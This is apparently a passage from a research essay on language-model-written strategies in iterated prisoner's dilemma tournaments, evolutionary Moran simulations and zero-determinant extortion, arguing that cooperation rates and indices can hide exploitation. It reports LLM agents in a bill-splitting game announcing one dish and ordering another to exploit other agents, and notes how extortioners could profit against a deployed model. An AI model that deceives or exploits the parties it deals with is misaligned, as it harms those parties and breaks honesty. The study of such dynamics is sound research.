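The cooperative and neutral strategies were almost the same. Most open with cooperation and then play roughly like tit-for-tat. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. Its aggressive strategies, which typically open with defection, cooperated in 26% of rounds against cooperative strategies and in 30% against each other.

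### The Moran process

To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. Their population has 12 agents. An agent has an attitude but no fixed strategy, and for every match it draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random. The process repeats these steps:

1. Every agent plays a match against each of the other 11, and its payoffs are added up.
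2. One agent is copied. An agent with a higher total is proportionally more likely to be chosen.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, with equal chances for all.
4. The process stops when all 12 agents have the same attitude.

There are no mutations, so an attitude that dies out cannot return.

The researchers started some runs with four agents of each attitude and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the agents, as Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*. Aggression would then take over in 33% of the balanced runs and 67% of those that started with an aggressive majority.

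ChatGPT-4o's default strategies show how selection works. In the balanced population, an aggressive agent meets three aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral opponents, and earns an average of 1.81, 2.09 and 2.26 points per round against each type, respectively. Its total across all eleven opponents is 22.8, while cooperative and neutral agents each total about 27.1. The next agent to be copied therefore has a 30% chance of being aggressive, slightly less than the one-third share of aggressive agents in the population. Over many steps, this small disadvantage reduces the chance that aggressive agents take over to well below 33%.

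With eight aggressive agents, all three totals are 21.4, so no attitude has an advantage at the start. Aggressive agents have few cooperative partners, but they make up for this by earning 1.81 from each other, more than the 1.55 that a cooperative agent earns from them.

### Which attitude took over

The next table gives the share of runs in which aggression took over in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, who ran each condition 100 times.

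| Model and prompt | Balanced start | Balanced, 10% errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

In runs without errors, aggressive strategies won less often than their starting share would predict. The exception was ChatGPT-4o's default strategies when the aggressive ones started in the majority. In that case, the aggressive strategies won very close to the predicted 67% of runs.

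In 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar extended the benchmark to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 500 runs per condition. From a balanced start without errors, cooperative populations were the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral populations were narrowly the most common in the other two. With the default prompt, aggression took over in 14% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 2% of each other model's runs.

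An aggressive majority won between 12% and 65% of runs without errors, and between 52% and 77% with errors. Even in the worst conditions, aggression usually did no better than its starting share of 67%. Only two of the 12 combinations exceeded that share, both from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zúñiga Bolívar then tested four Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Cooperative populations were the most common outcome in only six of 12 balanced, error-free conditions. When a second model retranslated eight of the 75 strategies in each set into Python, the most common outcome changed in five of the 12 conditions, and the number favoring cooperative populations rose to nine. All five changes were between cooperative and neutral populations, whose frequencies had been within about seven percentage points of each other.

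That count is a poor measure of cooperative bias because it depends on which of two nearly identical attitudes comes out ahead. The low share of aggressive takeovers is more reliable. It changed by at most four percentage points after the retranslation, and aggression was never the most common outcome in a balanced, error-free condition in these studies.

Running the Moran process 500 times reduces only the uncertainty from chance events within the population. Each result still depends on one set of 75 strategies, and a model asked again might write a different set. Retranslating the same default strategies from DeepSeek was enough to raise their share of aggressive takeovers from 9% to 13%.

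A takeover rate also differs from a cooperation rate. Populations made up of ChatGPT-4o's and Qwen3-Max's default aggressive agents both count as aggressive takeovers, but the ChatGPT-4o population cooperates in 30% of its actions and the Qwen3-Max population never cooperates.

### Average payoffs explain the takeovers

The takeover rates can be calculated approximately from the average payoffs. Cooperative and neutral agents earn nearly the same, so we can treat them as one group. With k aggressive agents in the population, let rₖ be the average total of an agent in this group divided by that of an aggressive agent. Because the agent to be replaced is picked at random, rₖ is also how much more likely the number of aggressive agents is to fall by one than to rise by one. Starting from i aggressive agents, the standard formula gives their chance of taking over as

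(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯rᵢ₋₁) / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₁₁).

The table compares this estimate with the simulations for the two default sets from 2025.

| Condition | ChatGPT-4o: calculated, simulated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: calculated, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 21%, 14% | 5%, 4% |
| Aggressive majority | 61%, 66% | 36%, 36% |
| Balanced, 10% errors | 20%, 16% | 14%, 15% |
| Aggressive majority, 10% errors | 52%, 59% | 48%, 41% |

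With 100 runs per condition, all eight differences are within two standard errors. This agreement was not guaranteed, since Knight and colleagues found that the formula can fail for strategies that randomise, because their payoffs vary from match to match.

For these sets, the Moran process adds little information about the strategies beyond their average payoffs. It shows what happens when agents with those payoffs compete in a population of 12.

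In ChatGPT-4o's balanced population, a cooperative agent gets 77% of its points from matches against the seven other cooperative and neutral agents, and 23% from its four matches against aggressive agents. An attitude can therefore take over a population even if it does badly against aggressive opponents, as long as agents with that attitude cooperate well with each other.

### Errors mainly damage cooperation between cooperators

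Execution errors usually helped aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors disguise aggression, because a defection might be an accident and other players therefore have less reason to retaliate. If this were the main cause, aggressive strategies should do noticeably better against cooperative ones when there are errors.

The payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default strategies point to a different cause.

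| Match | Without errors | With 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative against cooperative | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Aggressive against cooperative: aggressive's payoff | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Aggressive against cooperative: cooperative's payoff | 1.41 | 1.53 |

The aggressive strategies gained almost nothing against cooperative ones, which now slightly outscored them. But cooperative strategies earned nearly a point less per round when playing each other. Aggressive takeovers therefore rose from 4% to 15% because cooperation between cooperative strategies broke down, with almost no contribution from better exploitation.

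Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 at this error rate, so Claude's cooperative strategies were even worse than tit-for-tat at recovering from errors. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62, close to the 2.69 of generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/4.

With self-refine and errors, all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attitudes performed about equally. Average payoffs were between 1.95 and 2.24 in every pairing. The aggressive attitude won 37% of the balanced runs, close to the 33% expected if attitude made no difference.

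Newer models are not clearly more robust to errors. The extension measured how much errors reduced cooperative takeovers from a balanced start. The reduction averaged 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was not statistically significant. With an aggressive majority and the default prompt, errors raised aggressive takeovers from 12% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 36% to 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 19% to 77% for the Chinese model Qwen3-Max.

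These changes may not come from errors alone. In the Chinese extension, Zúñiga Bolívar had the models write separate strategies for noisy matches, so the strategies also differed between the error-free and noisy conditions.

### Cooperative strategies often lose head to head

These studies come closest to measuring exploitation when they match aggressive strategies against cooperative ones. The table shows the average payoffs for some of these pairings in games without errors. The last column divides the aggressive side's gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection, by the cooperative side's.

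| Model and prompt | Aggressive | Cooperative | Payoff gap | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, scenario | 2.12 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, scenario | 2.29 | 1.37 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-refine | 2.29 | 1.47 | 0.82 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 2.09 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.1, self-refine | 2.02 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

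Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies also tied. The large gaps are not typical, since 11 of the 18 combinations across the two models from 2025 and the four Chinese models have a ratio between 1.0 and 1.3.

The takeover rates don't reveal these differences in how well cooperative strategies cope with aggression. Aggression took over in 21% of balanced runs with GLM-5.1's scenario strategies and in 23% with its self-refined ones, but the payoff gap was 0.95 for the scenario strategies and 0.24 for the self-refined ones.

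Two sides can also score equally without cooperating with each other. Kimi K2.5's default aggressive and cooperative strategies each averaged 1.88 against the other and cooperated in 29% of rounds. These figures are possible only if they almost never cooperated in the same round. One side exploited the other in about 59% of rounds, equally often in each direction, and both defected in the remaining 41%. This pattern would result if many of the aggressive strategies opened with defection and then copied their opponent, because such a strategy and tit-for-tat take turns defecting for the whole match.

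The aggressive strategies look much less successful when compared with mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points. Their highest average against cooperative strategies in any of those 18 combinations was 2.57, so their average gain from extorting was negative in all of them. Extorting could still have raised their score in individual pairings, because each average covers 625 pairings of 25 strategies with 25 others.

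### A ratio of gains does not prove extortion

ChatGPT-4o's ratio of 2.0 is what an extortioner with χ = 2 would produce. But an average of many matches can have this ratio even if no player in any of them is an extortioner, as in the following mixture.

| What happens in the match | Share of matches | Aggressive's payoff | Cooperative's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 12% | 3 | 3 |
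| One always defects, the other always cooperates | 11% | 5 | 0 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 28% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both always defect | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **2.10** | **1.55** |

Apart from rounding, this mixture reproduces both of ChatGPT-4o's payoffs. It also reproduces the cooperation rates in these matches, which were 26% for the aggressive strategies and 37% for the cooperative ones. The real matches were surely more varied, but no one can distinguish them from this mixture using only the published averages.

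A strategy enforces a relation between the players' scores only if the relation holds whatever the other player does, so enforcement has to be tested with different opponents. When ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies played each other, they averaged 1.81 points. Two extortioners would hold each other to 1 point each, as Hilbe and colleagues pointed out in 2012, so these strategies can't all have been extortioners.

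Raising the baseline κ would not make these strategies fit an extortionate line either. If they all enforced the same line with χ above 1, κ would have to be 1.81, the payoff they earn against one another. On such a line, both players' payoffs must lie on the same side of the baseline, but against cooperative strategies, these strategies earned more than 1.81 and their opponents earned less.

The ratio of gains also becomes meaningless when gains are close to zero. Qwen3-Max's default aggressive strategies averaged 1.004 points against cooperative ones, which averaged 0.999. Always defect and tit-for-tat would average exactly these scores if they played each other for 1,000 rounds, because their scores would differ only in the first round. The ratio is −4, even though the aggressive strategies did not extort the cooperative ones.

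*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test. It uses the record of a match to estimate how often a player cooperates after each of the four outcomes, then finds the ZD relation that best fits these estimates and measures the remaining error. A player looks extortionate if this error is small and the best-fitting χ is above 1.

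A high win rate doesn't show that a strategy is extortionate. In the tournament of 204 strategies, always defect won 93% of its matches, while the pure extortioners with χ from 2 to 4 won 85% to 87%. Always defect also had a small fitting error, but its best-fitting χ was −2.9, so the method does not classify it as an extortioner. Applying this test to the language models' aggressive programs would require their round-by-round records, because average payoffs don't give the four probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

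### One index can hide the payoff gap

To compare models, Zúñiga Bolívar combines the payoffs into an "index of differential capabilities". The index is an aggressive agent's average payoff divided by a cooperative agent's, with each average taken over aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents, weighted equally. A value below 1 is supposed to indicate a cooperative advantage.

For GLM-5.1's scenario strategies, the calculation is

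[(1.54 + 2.12 + 2.09)/3] / [(1.17 + 3.00 + 3.00)/3] = 1.92/2.39 = 0.80.

The aggressive strategies outscored the cooperative ones by nearly a point per round when they met, but the index favours the cooperative side because it earned 3 points from each of its two friendly opponents. Other sets have almost the same index but very different score gaps between the two sides when they meet.

| Model and prompt | Index | Payoff gap, aggressive against cooperative |
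|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, scenario | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.5, scenario | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-Max, self-refine | 0.82 | 0.22 |

The index can even miss successful extortion. Suppose every aggressive agent is an extortioner with χ = 1.5, and all cooperative and neutral agents always cooperate. The extortioners earn 1 point from each other and 3.31 from everyone else, for an average of 2.54. The cooperators earn 2.54 from the extortioners and 3 from each other, for an average of 2.85. The index is 0.89, which would count as a cooperative advantage, although the extortioners extort every cooperator and earn more from them than they would from mutual cooperation.

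With χ = 3, the index would be 1.07, only slightly above parity. If the aggressive agents exploited these unconditional cooperators outright by always defecting, it would be 1.83. The index summarizes reasonably well how the attitudes would perform in a population with equal numbers of each, but it is a poor guide to whether one side can exploit the other.

### The model writes its own opponents

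In all these tournaments, the model under test also wrote the aggressive strategies, so its cooperative strategies may look robust only because the aggressive ones are weak. Willis and colleagues also entered the model-written strategies in a tournament with 11 well-known strategies written by people. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did poorly, although self-refine markedly improved ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies. The human-written strategies came from a 1996 paper, published long before anyone had described ZD extortion.

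A model may also be unwilling to write an effective exploitative strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of the original scenarios, in which academics decide whether to share their findings. The refusals stopped when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering. If reluctance also made the remaining aggressive strategies milder, part of the measured cooperative bias comes from the mildness of the opponents.

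A shorter conference version, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), concludes that users have few incentives to choose an aggressive attitude, because it lowers their own payoff, even though it lowers the opponent's more. That holds for users who can only ask ChatGPT-4o for an aggressive strategy. A user who supplies a strategy that is better at exploiting opponents, or writes one after studying the cooperative programs, might have a stronger incentive.

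In their 2026 work on larger groups, Willis and colleagues say a model should at least be able to resist exploitation and cooperate with copies of itself. They test this by mixing "exploitative" and "collective" strategies, but the same model again writes both. In a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund, they rate DeepSeek R1 as the most robust model because its groups do well even when every strategy is meant to be exploitative. Such groups can do well only if their strategies contribute a good deal, so the result shows that DeepSeek R1's exploitative strategies are mild. It does not show that its collective strategies could withstand harsher ones.

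Qwen3-Max's default aggressive strategies never cooperate, and its cooperative strategies cooperate with them in only 0.1% of rounds, or once in a 1,000-round match. The cooperative strategies evidently don't try to restore cooperation after mutual defection. An extortioner never does either, so a match between an extortioner and one of these cooperative strategies would probably end in permanent mutual defection, with each side earning 1 point per round. The averages for the other sets combine too many kinds of aggressive opponent to support a similar prediction.

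## How an extortioner changes the cooperation rate of a mixed population

A single extortioner barely lowers the cooperation rate of a population it can exploit. It lowers the rate much more in a population that resists, because agents resist extortion by defecting.

### One extortioner among eleven others

Suppose 12 agents all play each other in long matches. The 66 pairs have two players each, so there are 132 individual cooperation rates to average. Eleven of the agents always cooperate, and the twelfth is the extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, which cooperates with them in 7/11 of rounds.

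The cooperators play 55 matches among themselves, which give 110 rates of 100%. In each of the other 11 matches, the cooperator's rate is 100% and the extortioner's is 7/11, so the extortioner's 11 rates add up to 7. The population's cooperation rate is therefore (110 + 11 + 7)/132 = 128/132, or 97%.

The extortioner averages 41/11 = 3.73 points per round. Each cooperator earns 3 points in ten of its matches and 1.91 in its match against the extortioner, for an average of (30 + 1.91)/11 = 2.90.

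If tit-for-tat players replace the 11 cooperators, their matches with each other are still fully cooperative and contribute 110 as before, but their matches with the extortioner settle into mutual defection and contribute nothing. The population's cooperation rate falls to 110/132, or 83%. The extortioner averages 1 point, and each tit-for-tat player averages (30 + 1)/11 = 2.82.

The table adds Forgiver, the strategy that matches Claude Sonnet 4's one-round answers, and win-stay lose-shift.

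| The other 11 agents | Population's cooperation rate | Extortioner's own rate | Extortioner's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 97% | 64% | 3.73 | 2.90 |
| Forgiver | 92% | 40% | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 88% | 21% | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| Tit-for-tat | 83% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.82 |

This extortioner scores higher in populations with higher cooperation rates. It gets three quarters of the points that it and its partner earn above the mutual defection payoff. Agents that keep cooperating with it create more points to divide, so they raise both its payoff and the population's cooperation rate.

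The population's average payoff is just as misleading. It is 2.97 points with the unconditional cooperators, 1% below the maximum of 3, and 2.67 with the tit-for-tat players.

A cooperation rate of 97% can also occur without an extortioner, for example when twelve unconditional cooperators misplay 3% of their moves. The extortioner's effect also shrinks as the population grows. With one extortioner and N − 1 unconditional cooperators, the cooperation rate falls short of 100% by 4/(11N), which is 3 percentage points for 12 agents but only 0.07 for 512.

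### Figures that expose the extortioner

Among unconditional cooperators, each agent's own cooperation rate identifies the extortioner, which cooperates 64% of the time while everyone else cooperates 100% of the time. In each of its 11 matches, the extortioner earns 3.73 points and its partner earns 1.91, while in every other match both players earn 3. Averaging a cooperator's payoff over all its opponents hides most of this loss, because the average falls only from 3 to 2.90.

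These figures show that the agent exploits its partners, but the random player described earlier would produce the same figures. That player cooperates in 64% of rounds whatever its partner does. The two players differ only in how they react to the previous round. The extortioner cooperates 85% of the time after mutual cooperation and 27% after exploiting its partner, while the random player cooperates 64% of the time in either case.

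The extortioner's partners never defect, so even a complete record of these matches doesn't show how it reacts to being exploited or to mutual defection, which is half of its strategy. Among tit-for-tat players, an extortioner soon looks the same as an agent that always defects, and either one leaves the population's cooperation rate at 83%.

### Why extortioners rarely take over one population

Suppose successful agents are copied and unsuccessful ones disappear, as in the Moran process used to study cooperative bias. The extortioner earns far more than the unconditional cooperators at first, so it tends to multiply. But two extortioners earn only 1 point each when they meet, and they meet more often as they multiply. With six extortioners among the 12 agents, an extortioner averages 2.49 points and a cooperator 2.40. With seven, a cooperator does better, averaging 2.31 points to an extortioner's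 2.24.

In that process, a lone newcomer that earned the same as everyone else would take over the population 8.3% of the time (1 in 12). The χ = 3 extortioner would take over from unconditional cooperators 13% of the time, from Forgivers 5%, from win-stay lose-shift players 2% and from tit-for-tat players 0.03%. When it takes over, the cooperation rate falls from 97% to zero and everyone earns 1 point.

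An established population of extortioners is also easy to invade. If a newcomer gains g points above mutual defection against each of 11 extortioners, each extortioner gains χg from its one match with the newcomer and nothing from its ten matches with other extortioners. An extortioner's average gain is therefore χg/11, which is less than g when χ is below 11. With χ = 3, an unconditional cooperator among 11 extortioners averages 1.91 points, and the extortioners average 1.25.

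By the same reasoning, extortioners in a population of N agents can resist such newcomers only if χ is above N − 1. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* likewise finds that extortion is stable in small populations if the extortioners are demanding enough. In 2012, Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolving populations that could adopt any memory-one strategy. Populations with more than about ten members spent less time near extortion than chance would predict.

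Extortioners can still help a population become cooperative. In a population of defectors, an unconditional cooperator earns 0 and soon disappears, but an extortioner earns 1 point like everyone else, so extortioners can spread by chance. Once they are common, cooperating earns more than defecting. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* tested this by excluding every strategy close to extortion from its simulations. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never became cooperative.

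### Generosity replaces extortion

Generous strategies often replace extortionate ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy robust if no newcomer can replace it with a probability above 1/N, the chance level in a population of N agents. They derive exactly how generous a robust ZD strategy can be when selection is weak, meaning payoffs have only a small effect on which agents are copied.

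Recall that a generous player enforces 3 − x = χ(3 − y). If a newcomer's payoff against it is a points short of 3, the generous player's own payoff is χa points short. Under weak selection, the newcomer's shortfall counts 2N − 1 times towards its chance of taking over, and the generous player's counts N + 1 times. Even a newcomer that cooperates fully with its own copies therefore has no advantage if χ(N + 1) ≤ 2N − 1, or

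χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

For 12 agents the limit is 23/13, or about 1.77. It approaches 2 as the population grows but never reaches it, so the generous strategy with χ = 2 that won the 2012 tournament is not quite robust at any finite size. In a population of two, the limit is 1, so no generous strategy is robust.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 agents that started as extortioners and could change to any ZD strategy. The average baseline κ rose from the mutual defection payoff towards the mutual cooperation payoff. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

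In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift came to dominate as populations grew. Stewart and Plotkin also saw populations spend a lot of time near win-stay lose-shift, but they found a strategy that selection favours over it. In both studies, extortion did not last in large populations.

Generosity may not last either. Generous players and unconditional cooperators earn 3 points from each other and from their own copies, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that selfish strategies then return, and the cycle starts again. The loss of generous players can't be detected from the cooperation rate, which stays at 100% as unconditional cooperators replace them. An extortioner would average 2.20 points against generous players with χ = 2, less than it would earn by cooperating, but 3.73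 against unconditional cooperators.

### When extortioners do not meet each other

Extortioners' low scores against their own copies don't matter if they only meet members of another population. Hilbe and colleagues give hosts and symbionts, buyers and sellers, and rulers and subjects as examples. If the other population learns to cooperate, every extortioner with χ = 3 averages 3.73, however many there are.

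Extortion is now at risk because extortioners would earn even more, 5 points per round, by always defecting. It therefore lasts only in the population that adapts more slowly, where slowness acts as a commitment. In a simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, hosts whose symbionts adapted faster than they did eventually took more than 90% of the gains.

A widely deployed language model and the outside agents that deal with it are also two populations. In a tournament where every strategy plays every other and its own copies, extortioners score lower because of matches that wouldn't occur if they played only the deployed model. Extortion can therefore disappear from the tournament and still be profitable against the model. The best way to exploit the model depends on how it reacts. If it cooperates unconditionally and never changes, an opponent scores higher by always defecting. Extortion is better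 suited to a model that stops cooperating when cooperation doesn't raise its score.

Extortioners could also avoid the problem by recognising each other. Hilbe and colleagues mention strategies that extort only opponents who lack a shared tag. Suppose the χ = 3 extortioner cooperates fully with its own kind and extorts everyone else. Starting alone among 11 unconditional cooperators, it would take over the population in 26% of runs of the Moran process, twice as often as the ordinary extortioner. The final population would have a cooperation rate of 100%, although every member would extort an outsider.

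### Language models in hostile tournaments

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* mixed language models with classic programs. Most began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten programs, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. All the agents played each other in each of five phases, and the more successful strategies gained copies between phases.

In the most hostile tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and died out before the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and finished with 16 of the 24 places. The other eight went to a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection.

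The continuation probability δ was only 1/4, too low for either extortion or cooperation, so plain defection was the best strategy and extortion played no part in this result. The tournament's rules also exaggerated the difference between the models by squaring each strategy's relative score and, when there were too many agents, removing copies of the lowest-scoring strategy first. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points per move, close to Gemini's 2.21.

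GPT-4o mini also cooperated 95.7% of the time in a friendlier tournament, and survived. That tournament had a 10% chance of ending after each round and started with four copies each of three language models, a random player and a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy. The paper lists how often each model cooperated after each outcome. The fifth column below shows what the χ = 3 extortioner would average against each model in an endless match, calculated from these frequencies.

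| Model | Own cooperation rate | After being exploited | After mutual defection | Extortioner's payoff | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 62.6% | 39.7% | 3.02 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 47.3% | 16.3% | 2.15 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 9.1% | 15.1% | 1.58 | 6 |

Claude and GPT-4o mini cooperate at almost the same rate, but the extortioner would earn 0.87 points more per round from Claude. Survival is also a poor guide to how easily a model can be extorted, since Claude ended with more copies than GPT-4o mini.

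Claude's 3.02 is too close to 3 to show that extortion would be profitable. The frequencies come from matches against several kinds of opponent, and the model may react differently to an extortioner. All three models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025.

The published figures would help greatly in identifying an extortioner among these models. For example, every ZD strategy satisfies 3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ + p₄ = 1, whereas Gemini's cooperation frequencies in this tournament give 2.6. Its low tolerance of defection makes it a strict retaliator, not an extortioner. Payne and Alloui-Cros also released the full record of moves, from which anyone can calculate the payoffs for each pairing. The numbers of surviving copies alone would not show whether a model was an extortioner.

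### Two hundred and forty opponents in one average

Singh and colleagues pooled their language models' results against 240 classical strategies into total wins, score differences and cooperation rates. One extortioner would barely change an average over so many opponents. If a model cooperated with everyone and one of the 240 was the χ = 3 extortioner, that opponent would lower the model's average payoff by 1.09/240, or less than 0.005 points per round.

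Another measure, the "good partner" rating, is the share of matches in which a player cooperates at least as often as its opponent. The player who cooperates less in a match always scores more, so a player with a low rating often outscores its opponents. An extortioner among unconditional cooperators would get a low rating, but so would an agent that always defects. An agent that always cooperates gets a perfect rating, although it is the easiest to extort.

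Tit-for-tat should also get a perfect score, since it never outscores its opponent, but its rating in the paper's appendix is 67.1%. The same table lists the version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection as never retaliating, though by definition it answers every defection with a defection. Perhaps the rows describe how a model played against each strategy, which would make some of these figures possible. The table covers only 13 strategies, none of which is an extortioner, so the published figures would not reveal one.

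### Populations of hundreds

The workshop version of the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues simulates 512 users of AI assistants in games with four or 64 players. Each user picks one of three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and tells it to be either selfish or collective. Users then tend to copy the choices of others who earned more. Hilbe and colleagues noted in 2015 that ZD strategies also exist in social dilemmas with many players, so extortion is conceivable here.

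In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games. In the public goods game, where each contribution is doubled and divided among the group, only 4% of the possible gains from cooperation remained, compared with 65% in groups of four. The incentives explain much of this difference, because a player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64.

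In the public goods game, the study's main outcome, "welfare efficiency", is the same as the population's cooperation rate. Each contribution adds 1 point to the group's total, so the share of possible gains achieved equals the share of possible contributions made. Welfare efficiency can therefore hide exploitation just as a cooperation rate can. If 63 players always contributed and one never did, efficiency would be 98%, but the free-rider would earn 2.97 points per round and each of the others 1.97.

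The way users copy each other also makes a successful extortioner hard to find. A user who imitates a more successful peer adopts that peer's model and attitude, then draws a new program at random from the 512 that the model wrote with that attitude. If one of those programs were an extortioner, the imitator would have only a 1 in 512 chance of drawing it. Imitation can favor a model and attitude that do well, as selfish prompts to GPT-5.4 Mini did in two of the games with large groups, but it cannot select an individual program.

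The study also reports each set of programs' average cooperation rate over every history they could face in a short four-player game. These averages can mislead as well. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated 14% of the time in the public goods game, not much more than Claude's at 8% and GPT's at 9%. Yet groups made up only of Gemini's selfish programs achieved good outcomes, while groups of GPT's did almost as badly as possible. Three quarters of the histories lead up to the final round, when most selfish programs defect, so the average mostly reflects that round rather than the earlier ones, in which Gemini's programs cooperated far more.

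The complete reactions behind these averages might expose an extortioner, but the averages, population shares and welfare figures in the paper would not.

### A minority that lies and exploits

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports payoffs separately for each model in a mixed group, which makes exploitation much easier to see. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced an action and then chose what to do.

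Exploitation was strongest in a game where five agents split a restaurant bill. Each agent earns 3 points if all five order cheap dishes and 2 if all five order expensive ones. Ordering an expensive dish raises an agent's own payoff by 3.8 points and lowers everyone else's by 1.2, so ordering a cheap dish counts as cooperation. One agent's average lead over another, in points per round, is therefore five times the difference between the shares of rounds in which they ordered expensive dishes. We can use this to work out cooperation rates from the published payoffs.

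| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's cooperation rate | Others' rate | Group's rate | Lone agent's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, announces first | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 97% | 91% | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, announces first | Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 92% | 76% | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2, announces last | Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 90% | 72% | 6.31 | 1.82 |
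| Llama 4 Maverick, announces first | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 0% | 10% | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, announces first | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The pattern resembles the 12-agent example. The groups with the highest cooperation rates have a majority of Llamas and one agent that exploits them. In the group of Claude and GPT, no agent cooperates or gains at another's expense. Shi and colleagues warn that aggregate cooperation figures can hide exploitation within a group, and their own results support this.

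They attribute the exploitation to differences in how the models interpret announcements. Llama tends to treat another agent's announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own choice accordingly, while Claude and GPT treat announcements as non-binding. The payoff gaps appear in the first round and last for all ten. In one unexplained exception, two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents came out 2.85 points ahead.

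Lying rates are as ambiguous as cooperation rates. In single-model groups playing this game, Llama and GPT agents ordered a different dish from the one they had announced in more than 96% of cases. The Llama agents usually announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, which earned them 2.99 points each. The GPT agents all ordered expensive dishes and earned 2 points each.

Most of the exploitation in the table is plain defection. Claude ordered expensive dishes in 89% of rounds and left the Llamas with 1.95 points, slightly less than if everyone had done the same. An extortioner has to leave its partners better off than under mutual defection, or they have no reason to cooperate.

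The published payoffs show that GPT-5.2 exploited the Llamas, but showing that it extorted them would require its reactions to each outcome, which the paper does not report. GPT looks more like an extortioner when it announces first. It cooperated in 66% of those rounds, close to the 64% of the χ = 3 extortioner among unconditional cooperators. Its payoff exceeded 2 points by 2.15 and the Llamas' by 0.60, a ratio of 3.6. But these are averages over 20 trials, and GPT could have produced them by cooperating throughout 13 trials and defecting throughout the other seven. When it announced last, it always defected and the Llamas earned less than 2 points, so there was no sign of a fixed relation between the payoffs.

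## How to test whether a cooperative agent can be extorted

To find out whether an agent would give in to an extortioner, researchers have to make it play against extortioners and measure the results. Recognising an extortioner is a separate task that requires only a record of the extortioner's moves. Most existing tests of language models do neither, because their opponents do not extort and their strategy labels do not include extortion.

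### Recognising an extortioner from its moves

Knight and colleagues start from the record of a match and proceed in three steps:

1. Count how often the player cooperated after cc, cd, dc and dd. These shares are estimates of p₁ to p₄.
2. Find the closest strategy that enforces a line through mutual defection. For such a strategy, (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) equals α(2, −1, 4, 0) + β(2, 4, −1, 0), where the two lists are the players' gains above P. A least-squares fit gives α and β, and χ = −β/α.
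3. Add up the squared differences between the estimates and the fit. This sum is the misfit.

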